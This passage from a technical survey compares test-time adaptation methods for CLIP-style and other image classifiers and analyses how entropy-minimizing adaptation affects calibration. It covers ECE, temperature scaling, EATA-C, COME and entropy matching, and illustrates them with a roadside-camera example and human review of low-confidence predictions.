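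PromptAlign (2023) keeps TPT's entropy loss and adds a second loss, the distance between the means and variances of the views' features inside the image encoder and those recorded on ImageNet. It tunes prompts for both encoders to reduce this distance along with the entropy. FOA later used a similar distance as part of its score.

PromptAlign needs source statistics and also seems to depend on labeled training. In an ablation in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024), it was 59.0 percent accurate when its prompts had first been trained on 16 labeled images per class, compared with 54.6 percent for TPT. Without that training, its accuracy was 45.5 percent, 1.6 points below plain CLIP. Labeled training contributes so much to the higher score that the comparison with TPT provides little evidence about whether aligning statistics helps.

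TDA, from 2024, changes no parameters. It stores the features of earlier test images in two caches. The positive cache holds features from confident predictions for each class, and the negative cache holds features from less confident ones, which help rule classes out. To classify a new image, TDA combines the image's similarity to the class descriptions with its similarity to the stored features.

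Suppose an image of a bus in fog has a similarity of 0.25 to the bus description and 0.26 to the truck description, so CLIP classifies it as a truck. The positive cache contains earlier images of vehicles in fog, and the new image has a similarity of 0.90 to the stored buses and 0.70 to the stored trucks. In a simplified version that adds a tenth of the cache similarity, the scores become 0.34 for bus and 0.33 for truck, so the prediction changes to "bus". The cache helps because its images also contain fog, which the text descriptions don't mention.

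TDA and T3A both build class templates from confident test features and depend on predicted labels, but TDA keeps the text vectors as part of the score. TDA also learns from a stream, so it suits the roadside camera better than unrelated photographs from many users.

### The mismatch with contrastive training

TPT and MEMO minimize entropy over a list of classes, but CLIP never learned to choose from such a list. During training, each image in a batch of $n$ pairs had to match its own caption better than the other $n-1$ captions:

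$$-\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_j}}.$$

A second term required each caption to match its own image better than the other images. This *contrastive* loss compares the members of a batch, whereas class entropy is computed for each image separately. Goyal and colleagues argue that the best test-time loss follows from the training loss. If so, a test-time objective for CLIP should also compare images and descriptions within a batch.

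CLIPTTA, a 2025 method, replaces class entropy with a soft contrastive loss over a batch of test images. Suppose a collapsed model labels all four images in a batch as buses, which can bring class entropy to zero. If we give each image the description of its predicted class, the batch contains four identical descriptions. Each image matches all four equally well, so each description gets a probability of 1/4. The contrastive loss is then $\log 4\approx1.39$, so collapse no longer minimizes it.

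A contrastive loss has the same drawback as diversity terms. If all four images really show buses, the loss is just as high, even though the predictions are right. It should therefore help most on shuffled streams with many classes. This drawback also matters less for TPT than for continual adaptation, since TPT restores the prompt after every image and can't collapse over time.

### Comparisons under one protocol

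In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran 15 adaptation methods with the same models, templates and data. The table shows percent accuracy for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The fourth column averages ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The last two columns give the time and memory for 1,000 ImageNet images with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The second row comes from Shu and colleagues, whose results for plain CLIP and TPT closely match those of Sheng and colleagues.

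| Method | Ten other datasets | ImageNet-A | Four other ImageNet sets | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one template | 55.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 71 s | 1.4 GB |
| CLIP, 80 templates | 56.6 | 23.2 | 52.2 | – | – |
| TPT | 57.8 | 26.5 | 52.4 | 442 s | 14.7 GB |
| ZERO | 55.8 | 29.9 | 51.9 | 384 s | 1.6 GB |
| MTA | 56.8 | 27.8 | 52.0 | 124 s | 1.5 GB |
| TDA | 58.1 | 22.9 | 51.5 | 74 s | 1.4 GB |
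| BoostAdapter | 58.6 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 188 s | 1.7 GB |
| ECALP | 59.4 | 22.3 | 52.0 | 78 s | 1.4 GB |

*On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* introduced MTA, which gives more weight to views whose features lie close to those of other views. The paper reports that MTA outperforms prompt tuning, but here the two are about equal on the ImageNet sets and TPT is a point ahead on the others. BoostAdapter combines a cache of earlier images with confident views of the current one. ECALP links test images and class descriptions in a graph and passes labels between similar ones.

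ZERO matches prompt tuning on the ImageNet sets, where it gains most on ImageNet-A. On the ten other datasets, ZERO shows no gain, while TPT still gains 2 points. Sukumar and Thayasiyam's results with ViT-B/16 show the same pattern. Averaging selected views without tuning gave 63.5 percent accuracy on those ten datasets, about the same as plain CLIP. A crop may remove the detail that distinguishes two types of aircraft or flower, and ZERO cannot recover it, whereas TPT makes its final prediction from the whole image.

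Caches, by contrast, help more on the ten datasets than on ImageNet-A. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) states that they generally adapt better than prompt-based methods, and all three caching and graph methods in the table do so on the ten datasets. Much of TDA's gain comes from satellite images, where accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 percent. On ImageNet-A, TDA and ECALP gain about a point or less, and BoostAdapter does better because it also uses views.

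The options that need about as much compute as plain CLIP are more templates and a cache. On the ImageNet sets other than ImageNet-A, CLIP with 80 templates comes within 0.2 points of TPT and is more accurate than ZERO, MTA, TDA and ECALP. On the ten other datasets, TDA is 1.5 points more accurate than CLIP with 80 templates, and ECALP is 2.8 points more accurate. Adaptation methods can also use several templates, so the gains from templates and adaptation might partly add up. In a test on images of textures, Sheng and colleagues found that better templates raised ZERO's accuracy by 3.1 points and plain CLIP's by 0.9, but lowered the accuracy of some online methods.

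The timings depend on the software as well as the methods. Farina and colleagues describe ZERO as almost 10 times faster than TPT, while Sheng and colleagues found that it took only 13 percent less time. MTA processes just as many views and took a third of ZERO's time, so ZERO's result here probably reflects its implementation. The memory saving is clearer. ZERO uses about a ninth as much memory as TPT because it doesn't store activations for a backward pass.

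Methods that learn from a stream can also learn from bad examples. When Sheng and colleagues mixed in adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors, TDA's accuracy on the ordinary images fell from 58.1 to 56.5 percent, only half a point above plain CLIP. Voting gave some protection against such images. On adversarial images from 11 datasets, plain CLIP was 1.8 percent accurate, TPT 1.9 and ZERO 37.7. But Sheng and colleagues designed the attacks against plain CLIP, and an attacker who knew about the voting could probably cause more errors.

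Adaptation improves accuracy less when developers have already fine-tuned CLIP. On the ten datasets, TPT gained 0.9 points over CoOp's prompt and 0.7 over MaPLe, which trains prompts for both encoders. On TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images, TPT and ZERO lowered accuracy, while ECALP raised it from 36.2 to 41.2 percent.

Sheng and colleagues also tested SigLIP, a 2023 model that has the same two-encoder design but was trained with a loss that scores each image–text pair separately. The table shows percent accuracy with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. TPS uses TPT's loss but shifts the text vectors directly, so it doesn't have to run the text encoder again.

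| Method | Ten other datasets | ImageNet-A | Four other ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 73.9 | 45.1 | 75.0 |
| TPT | 74.1 | 46.7 | 75.7 |
| ZERO | 71.4 | 61.8 | 76.4 |
| MTA | 73.4 | 58.0 | 76.7 |
| TPS | 73.7 | 58.5 | 77.1 |

TPT yields almost no gain on SigLIP. This fits the objection about mismatched training, since a softmax over classes is even further from SigLIP's training than from CLIP's. But TPS minimizes the same entropy and gains much more, so the loss can't be the only reason. Sheng and colleagues kept each method's original settings, so TPT's learning rate may not suit SigLIP.

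The choice of model affects accuracy more than any of these methods. Without adaptation, SigLIP is about 10 points more accurate than CLIP with an image encoder of the same design, both on the five ImageNet sets and on the ten others. The main exception is ImageNet-A, where ZERO adds almost 17 points to SigLIP, probably because many objects in that set take up a small part of the picture and cropping can enlarge them. For distant vehicles on the roadside camera, classifying several crops could be worth the extra computation even with a newer model.

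## Calibration after adaptation

Adaptation can reduce a model's errors and still make it less trustworthy, because its confidence (the probability it gives its top class) can rise faster than its accuracy. Suppose the roadside camera's classifier labels 1,000 foggy images before and after adapting. The table splits the images into two groups by confidence.

| | Confident group | Uncertain group | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
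|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 images at 85%, 400 correct | 500 images at 45%, 200 correct | 60% | 65% |
| After | 900 images at 95%, 648 correct | 100 images at 45%, 32 correct | 68% | 90% |

Adaptation prevents 80 errors, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 to 22 points.

The usual measure of this gap is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of images $n_b$ out of $N$:

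$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

If each group in the table is one bin, the ECE after adaptation is $0.9\times0.23+0.1\times0.13=0.22$.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and errors in the two directions can cancel within a bin. Nado and colleagues warn that ECE also depends on the number of bins, and that a useless model can have a very low score. For example, a classifier that always gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1 percent is right 0.1 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero.

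The Brier score does penalize that classifier. If $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the score for one image is $\sum_k(p_k-y_k)^2$. Its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But the score combines accuracy and calibration in one number. With two classes, a model that is 60 percent accurate at 65 percent confidence scores 0.485, and one that is 71 percent accurate at 90 percent confidence scores 0.484, although the second is far more overconfident.

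### Recomputed statistics and uncertain regions

Recomputing the normalization statistics usually improves calibration on corrupted images. Nado and colleagues' explanation is that source statistics leave many activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, where nothing ensures that the predictions are sensible or suitably uncertain. They fitted normal distributions to the activations in a small ResNet's last hidden layer and found that the Brier score got worse as the test distribution moved away from the training distribution.

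Recomputing the normalization statistics brings activations back into range and seems to move them to regions where the model is uncertain. The second effect matters for calibration because activations within range could still land where the model is confidently wrong. On ImageNet-C, recomputation slightly lowered ResNet-50's confidence and raised its accuracy at a given confidence level. Nado and colleagues suggest that confidence stays below its level on clean images because the activations' covariances still don't match those from training.

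Correcting only the last normalization layer of an ordinary network isn't enough, because it can't make up for the uncorrected layers before it. But when Nado and colleagues trained a network whose only normalization layer came just before the final classifier, recomputing that layer's statistics kept most of the improvement in calibration.

The results were mixed for natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, recomputation lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 8.5 to 6.5 percent, but the Brier score rose by about 6 percent because accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, and if the network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence fell by 5.7 points. For an ensemble of ten networks, which was already well calibrated, ECE rose from 2.0 to 2.6 percent. On ImageNet-A, ECE fell from 40.7 to 29.0 percent, but the model was still badly overconfident because it was right less than 2 percent of the time.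 Recomputation also worsened the calibration of the network pretrained with 300 million extra images.

### Why entropy minimization rewards confidence

Tent's gradient steps have a different effect on confidence. Suppose we multiply all of an image's logits $z_k$ by a factor $a>0$. The top class stays the same, but the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{da}=-a\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the original logits, weighted by the resulting class probabilities. The variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so larger logits always lower the entropy, whether or not the prediction is right.

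Training with labels would limit how confident the model becomes. If a two-class model is right on 68 percent of images and assigns confidence $c$ to every prediction, its average cross-entropy is $-0.68\log c-0.32\log(1-c)$, which is lowest at $c=0.68$. The entropy of the same predictions keeps falling as $c$ approaches 1. Tent can increase confidence by raising the scales in its normalization layers to enlarge the logits.

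Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table shows both in percent for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization and a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, ECE | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
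| Recomputed statistics | 33.7 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 8.8 |
| SAR | 44.0 | 10.3 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| MEMO | 23.1 | 19.5 | 45.6 | 35.6 |

For the ResNet, recomputing the normalization statistics removed most of the calibration error, but Tent's gradient steps brought more than half of it back. Tent still left the network better calibrated than it was without adaptation, so comparing Tent only with the unadapted model would hide the harm from the entropy loss. On ImageNet-R, the two effects canceled almost exactly, with an ECE of 17.7 percent without adaptation, 13.4 percent with recomputed statistics and 17.8 percent with Tent.

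Tent's effect on calibration also varied between corruptions. For reduced contrast, its ECE was 21.9 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for recomputation alone. In fog, Tent had the lower ECE, at 3.4 percent compared with 5.4 percent. The recomputed network may have been underconfident in fog, in which case extra confidence would help. The roadside camera could therefore get both better accuracy and better calibration from Tent, at least at first.

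Longer adaptation probably makes overconfidence worse. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tracked Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and found that it rose steadily to about three times its initial value, although the type of noise never changed.

Tent and EATA are harder to compare in the table because Tan and colleagues reset Tent before each corruption but never reset EATA or SAR. On the first corruption, where resetting makes no difference, EATA had a slightly lower ECE than Tent with the ResNet (10.5 against 11.7 percent). By the fourth, EATA's ECE had reached 18.5 percent. Its high average may therefore come more from running longer without a reset than from how it chooses images.

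MEMO is the most overconfident method in the table even though it resets after every image. Unlike Tent, it updates before it predicts, so each prediction reflects the full update.

### Temperature scaling fitted on source data

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$. A developer chooses $T$ to minimize cross-entropy on labeled validation data. The top class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

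A temperature fitted on source data may be wrong for the target. Suppose a two-class model is 90 percent accurate on clear images but 95 percent confident. A temperature of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90 percent. After adaptation to fog, the model is 68 percent accurate and 90 percent confident, and the same temperature lowers its confidence only to 84 percent. Matching its confidence to its accuracy would take a temperature of about 2.9. Tent also keeps changing the size of the logits, so a temperature that is right for the first hour of fog could be wrong by the tenth.

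Nado and colleagues found that temperature scaling with source statistics worked less well on corrupted images than recomputing the statistics. Even on ImageNetV2, where the shift is mild, temperature scaling lowered ResNet-50's ECE only from 8.5 to 8.0 percent. They describe recomputation as a kind of temperature scaling that adapts to each batch without labels, because each layer divides by the standard deviation of the current activations.

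The operator could also fit a target temperature on the 100 labeled frames suggested earlier for choosing Tent's settings. With so few labels, the accuracy estimate would typically be off by about 5 points, still much less than the 22-point gap. The operator would have to refit the temperature after further adaptation.

### EATA-C and agreement with a sub-network

Tan and colleagues' method, EATA-C, replaces EATA's entropy loss with one that doesn't reward confidence directly. They distinguish *model uncertainty*, which better parameters could reduce, from *data uncertainty*, which remains because an image is damaged or ambiguous. To estimate both, EATA-C classifies each selected image twice, once with the full network and once with a sub-network that randomly skips some layers.

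If $\hat y$ is the full network's prediction and $\hat y_{sub}$ the sub-network's, the first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_c=\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_{sub}\,\|\,\hat y_{fuse}\big),\qquad \hat y_{fuse}=\frac{\hat y+(1-p)\,\hat y_{sub}}{2-p},$$

where $p$ is a constant that controls the mixture. The method treats $\hat y$ as fixed, so the gradient moves the sub-network toward the full network. If both give "bus" a probability of 0.6, the loss is zero and nothing pushes the probability toward 1.

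The second part adjusts confidence. If the full network and the sub-network predict the same top class, EATA-C lowers the sub-network's entropy, and if they differ, it raises it. For example, if the full network gives "bus" 0.6 and "truck" 0.4, EATA-C makes a sub-network that favors "bus" more confident and one that favors "truck" less confident. EATA-C also keeps EATA's image selection and Fisher penalty.

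In the same ImageNet-C test, EATA-C had 49.5 percent accuracy and 5.7 percent ECE with the ResNet, and 66.7 percent accuracy and 5.1 percent ECE with the transformer. It had higher accuracy and lower ECE than EATA, although its ECE with the ResNet was still twice that of recomputation alone. On ImageNet-R, EATA-C was the only method that lowered ECE for both networks. Recomputation also lowered it for the ResNet but can't be used with the transformer.

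An ablation on the transformer, with a reset before each corruption, shows where the gains come from.

| Loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 65.6% | 3.3% |
| Entropy adjustment only | 53.4% | 4.1% |
| Both | 65.9% | 2.5% |
| Both, with Fisher penalty and image selection | 65.9% | 3.3% |

Agreement with the sub-network provides nearly all of the accuracy gain and most of the calibration gain. Selecting images reduces computation but loses some of the calibration gain.

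The two kinds of uncertainty are less clearly separated than their names imply, because both parts of the loss use the same pair of predictions. If the predictions disagree, the image might be ambiguous or the model might not have learned enough, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also tested networks that had learned to skip layers during their original training. A downloaded model without that training might produce much worse sub-networks.

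### COME and the length of the logit vector

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, keep an entropy loss but give the model another way to lower it, which is to say "I don't know". They treat the exponentials of the logits, $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. With $C$ classes and $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$, the model assigns each class a belief $b_k$ and keeps an uncertainty $u$:

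$$b_k=\frac{\alpha_k-1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{C}{S},\qquad u+\sum_k b_k=1.$$

If $\alpha=(6,3,1)$, the softmax probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the beliefs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the uncertainty $u$ is 0.3. Multiplying every $\alpha_k$ by ten leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but reduces $u$ to 0.03. COME minimizes the entropy of the distribution formed by the beliefs and $u$, so assigning all the mass to $u$ is also a solution. One weakness of COME is that ordinary cross-entropy training depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the total $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$.

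To stop the model from simply enlarging its logits, the method also treats the length of the logit vector as a constant in the gradient at each step, which removes the direct reward for scaling up all the logits. In the ablation, this constraint contributed more to average accuracy than the Dirichlet model did. With a vision transformer, average accuracy was 52.8 percent for Tent, 52.7 percent with the new entropy alone, 60.9 percent with the length constraint alone and 61.2 percent with both. But on the worst corruption, adding the new entropy to the length constraint raised accuracy from 25.5 to 51.7 percent.

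The theoretical guarantee is weak. If the uncertainty stays within $\delta$ of its original value $u_0$, Zhang and colleagues prove that confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+(C-1)\,e^{-C/(u_0-\delta)}}.$$

With 1,000 classes, the exponential is at most $e^{-1000}$, so the limit is indistinguishable from 100 percent. The proof uses $\log S$ where the definition of $u$ has $S$. If we use the definition and keep the proof's assumption that no logit is negative, we get a much more useful limit of $1-(C-1)(u_0-\delta)/C$. In the three-class example with $\delta=0$, this limit is 80 percent. But the algorithm doesn't enforce the condition on $u$. It only restrains changes from the current model at each step, so small changes could add up.

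Zhang and colleagues mainly measure uncertainty with a false positive rate instead of ECE. They set the confidence threshold so that it flags 95 percent of the wrong predictions, then measure the share of correct predictions it also flags. This rate shows how well confidence ranks predictions, but not whether the confidence values are accurate. On ImageNet-C, COME changed the two measures as follows, in percent.

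| Method | Accuracy, entropy loss | Accuracy, COME | False positives, entropy loss | False positives, COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| EATA | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 63.8 |
| SAR | 54.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.8 |

Without adaptation, accuracy was 39.8 percent and the false positive rate was 67.5 percent. Most of COME's accuracy gain for Tent came on snow and frost, where plain entropy minimization had collapsed. COME's largest reported gain, from 30.4 to 65.1 percent, was for SAR on a stream of changing corruptions without resets. SAR's own reset rule, which is meant to limit such a collapse, was disabled in that comparison.

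### Matching the source entropies

In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) try to match the distribution of prediction entropies on test images to the original model's distribution on source images, rather than minimize entropy. The method needs some unlabeled source images, which it processes once before deployment.

For each test image, it finds the percentile $u$ of the prediction's entropy $Z$ among the source entropies. If nothing has shifted, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method bets against this by multiplying an imaginary fortune by

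$$1+\epsilon(u-0.5),$$

where it learns $\epsilon$ from earlier images. A positive $\epsilon$ is a bet that entropies are too high. The same value determines a target percentile,

$$Q(u)=\tfrac12\epsilon u^2+\left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)u,$$

and the model takes a gradient step to reduce $\tfrac12(Z-\tilde Z)^2$, where $\tilde Z$ is the source entropy at percentile $Q(u)$. With $\epsilon=1$, an image at the 90th percentile gets the 85.5th as its target, so its entropy should fall. With $\epsilon=-1$, an image at the 10th percentile gets the 14.5th, so its entropy should *rise*. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the target equals the current entropy and the model doesn't change.

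Their simulated example shows the difference even without a distribution shift. Its two classes overlap so much that no sparse region separates them. Minimizing entropy moved the decision boundary until the classifier always predicted the same class, while matching entropies left the boundary near its correct position.

On severely corrupted ImageNet-C images arriving one at a time, entropy matching raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7 to 67.4 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for EATA. With a group-normalization ResNet-50, entropy matching barely beat EATA, by 38.9 to 38.6 percent. On clean ImageNet images, all the methods kept about the same accuracy, but the entropy-minimizing ones tended to raise ECE, while entropy matching hardly changed it.

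That result covers calibration only when there is no shift. On corrupted images, perfectly matching the original distribution of entropies could cause overconfidence. Suppose a model is 80 percent accurate and well calibrated on clear images. If it reaches only 67 percent in fog, but adaptation restores the same distribution of entropies, it will probably be about as confident as it was on clear images, and therefore overconfident by roughly 13 points. Bar and colleagues also note that a change in class frequencies can trigger unnecessary adaptation.

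Even without adaptation, an operator can use the imaginary fortune as an alarm for shift, without labels. The alarm can be set at 100 times the starting value, because if there is no shift, the probability that the fortune ever reaches that level is at most 1 percent.

### Spreading class descriptions apart

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) has the same problem because it also minimizes entropy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing adapted and unadapted predictions on images whose top class didn't change. Accuracy on those images is the same before and after adaptation, so any loss of calibration must come from the change in confidence.

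*C-TPT* (2024) looks at the text vectors $t_k$ that CLIP computes for the $C$ class descriptions. Its *average text feature dispersion* is their mean distance from their center $\bar t$:

$$\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\lVert t_k-\bar t\rVert.$$

Across several CLIP models and datasets, prompts with greater dispersion had lower ECE. C-TPT therefore tunes the prompt to increase dispersion and lower entropy.

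Greater dispersion doesn't always separate the classes. If the vectors for "bus" and "truck" both point at 0° and those for "car" and "bicycle" both point at 180°, the dispersion is 1, the highest possible value for vectors of length 1, but CLIP can't distinguish a bus from a truck. *O-TPT* (2025) instead penalizes arrangements like this one by encouraging the class vectors to be at right angles to each other, and argues that this improves calibration more than increasing dispersion does. But CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder uses vectors with 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can all be at right angles to each other, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

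*A-TPT* (2025) avoids that limit by maximizing the smallest angle between any two class vectors. It reports that this works better than either of the other two objectives, with several image encoders.

It isn't obvious why spreading the vectors should reduce overconfidence. The difference between two classes' logits is $s\,v\cdot(t_a-t_b)$, which can grow as the class vectors move apart, so none of these terms limits confidence directly. Prompts that damage the text vectors could also produce the correlation by both bunching the vectors together and worsening calibration.

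*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* replaces the entropy loss because minimizing entropy on altered views of an image does little to control TPT's confidence on the original. The new loss builds a target from these views and also uses the target's entropy to account for how uncertain each image is. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy and significantly better calibration.

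### Deferring to people and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Many systems act on confident predictions and send the rest to a person. Suppose the camera's operator reviews every image with a confidence below 80 percent. In the example at the start of this section, 500 images skip review before adaptation, and the model misclassifies 100 of them. After adaptation, 900 skip review, and the model misclassifies 252. Adaptation reduces the total number of errors but more than doubles the number that reach the traffic system without review.

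If adaptation raised all confidences but kept their order, using a higher threshold or reviewing a fixed share of the least confident images would solve this. Neither helps when right and wrong predictions have nearly the same confidence. Zhang and colleagues' average results on severely corrupted images suggest that, to catch 95 percent of the errors, a person would have to review about 84 percent of all images without adaptation, 82 percent with Tent and 78 percent with Tent and COME. Much of this small reduction comes from the models making fewer errors.

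A classifier should also reject images that belong to none of its classes. If a horse walks onto the road and the classifier has no class for horses, Tent instead trains it to be more confident that the image shows one of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing moderately noisy ImageNet images with an equal number of images from unknown classes. On average across five such mixtures and one stream without unknown classes, Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 64.4 to 68.6 percent, but it also raised the false positive rate from 66.3 to 68.3 percent. Adding COME to Tent brought accuracy up to 71.0 percent and the false positive rate down to 61.6 percent. On the stream without unknown classes, however, COME slightly raised Tent's false positive rate, from 63.2 to 64.7 percent.

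Human review doesn't reveal overconfidence if people see only the uncertain images, so the operator should also have someone label a random sample of the confident ones. In the example, a random sample of 100 from the 900 confident predictions would contain about 28 errors, rather than the five expected from the model's stated confidence.
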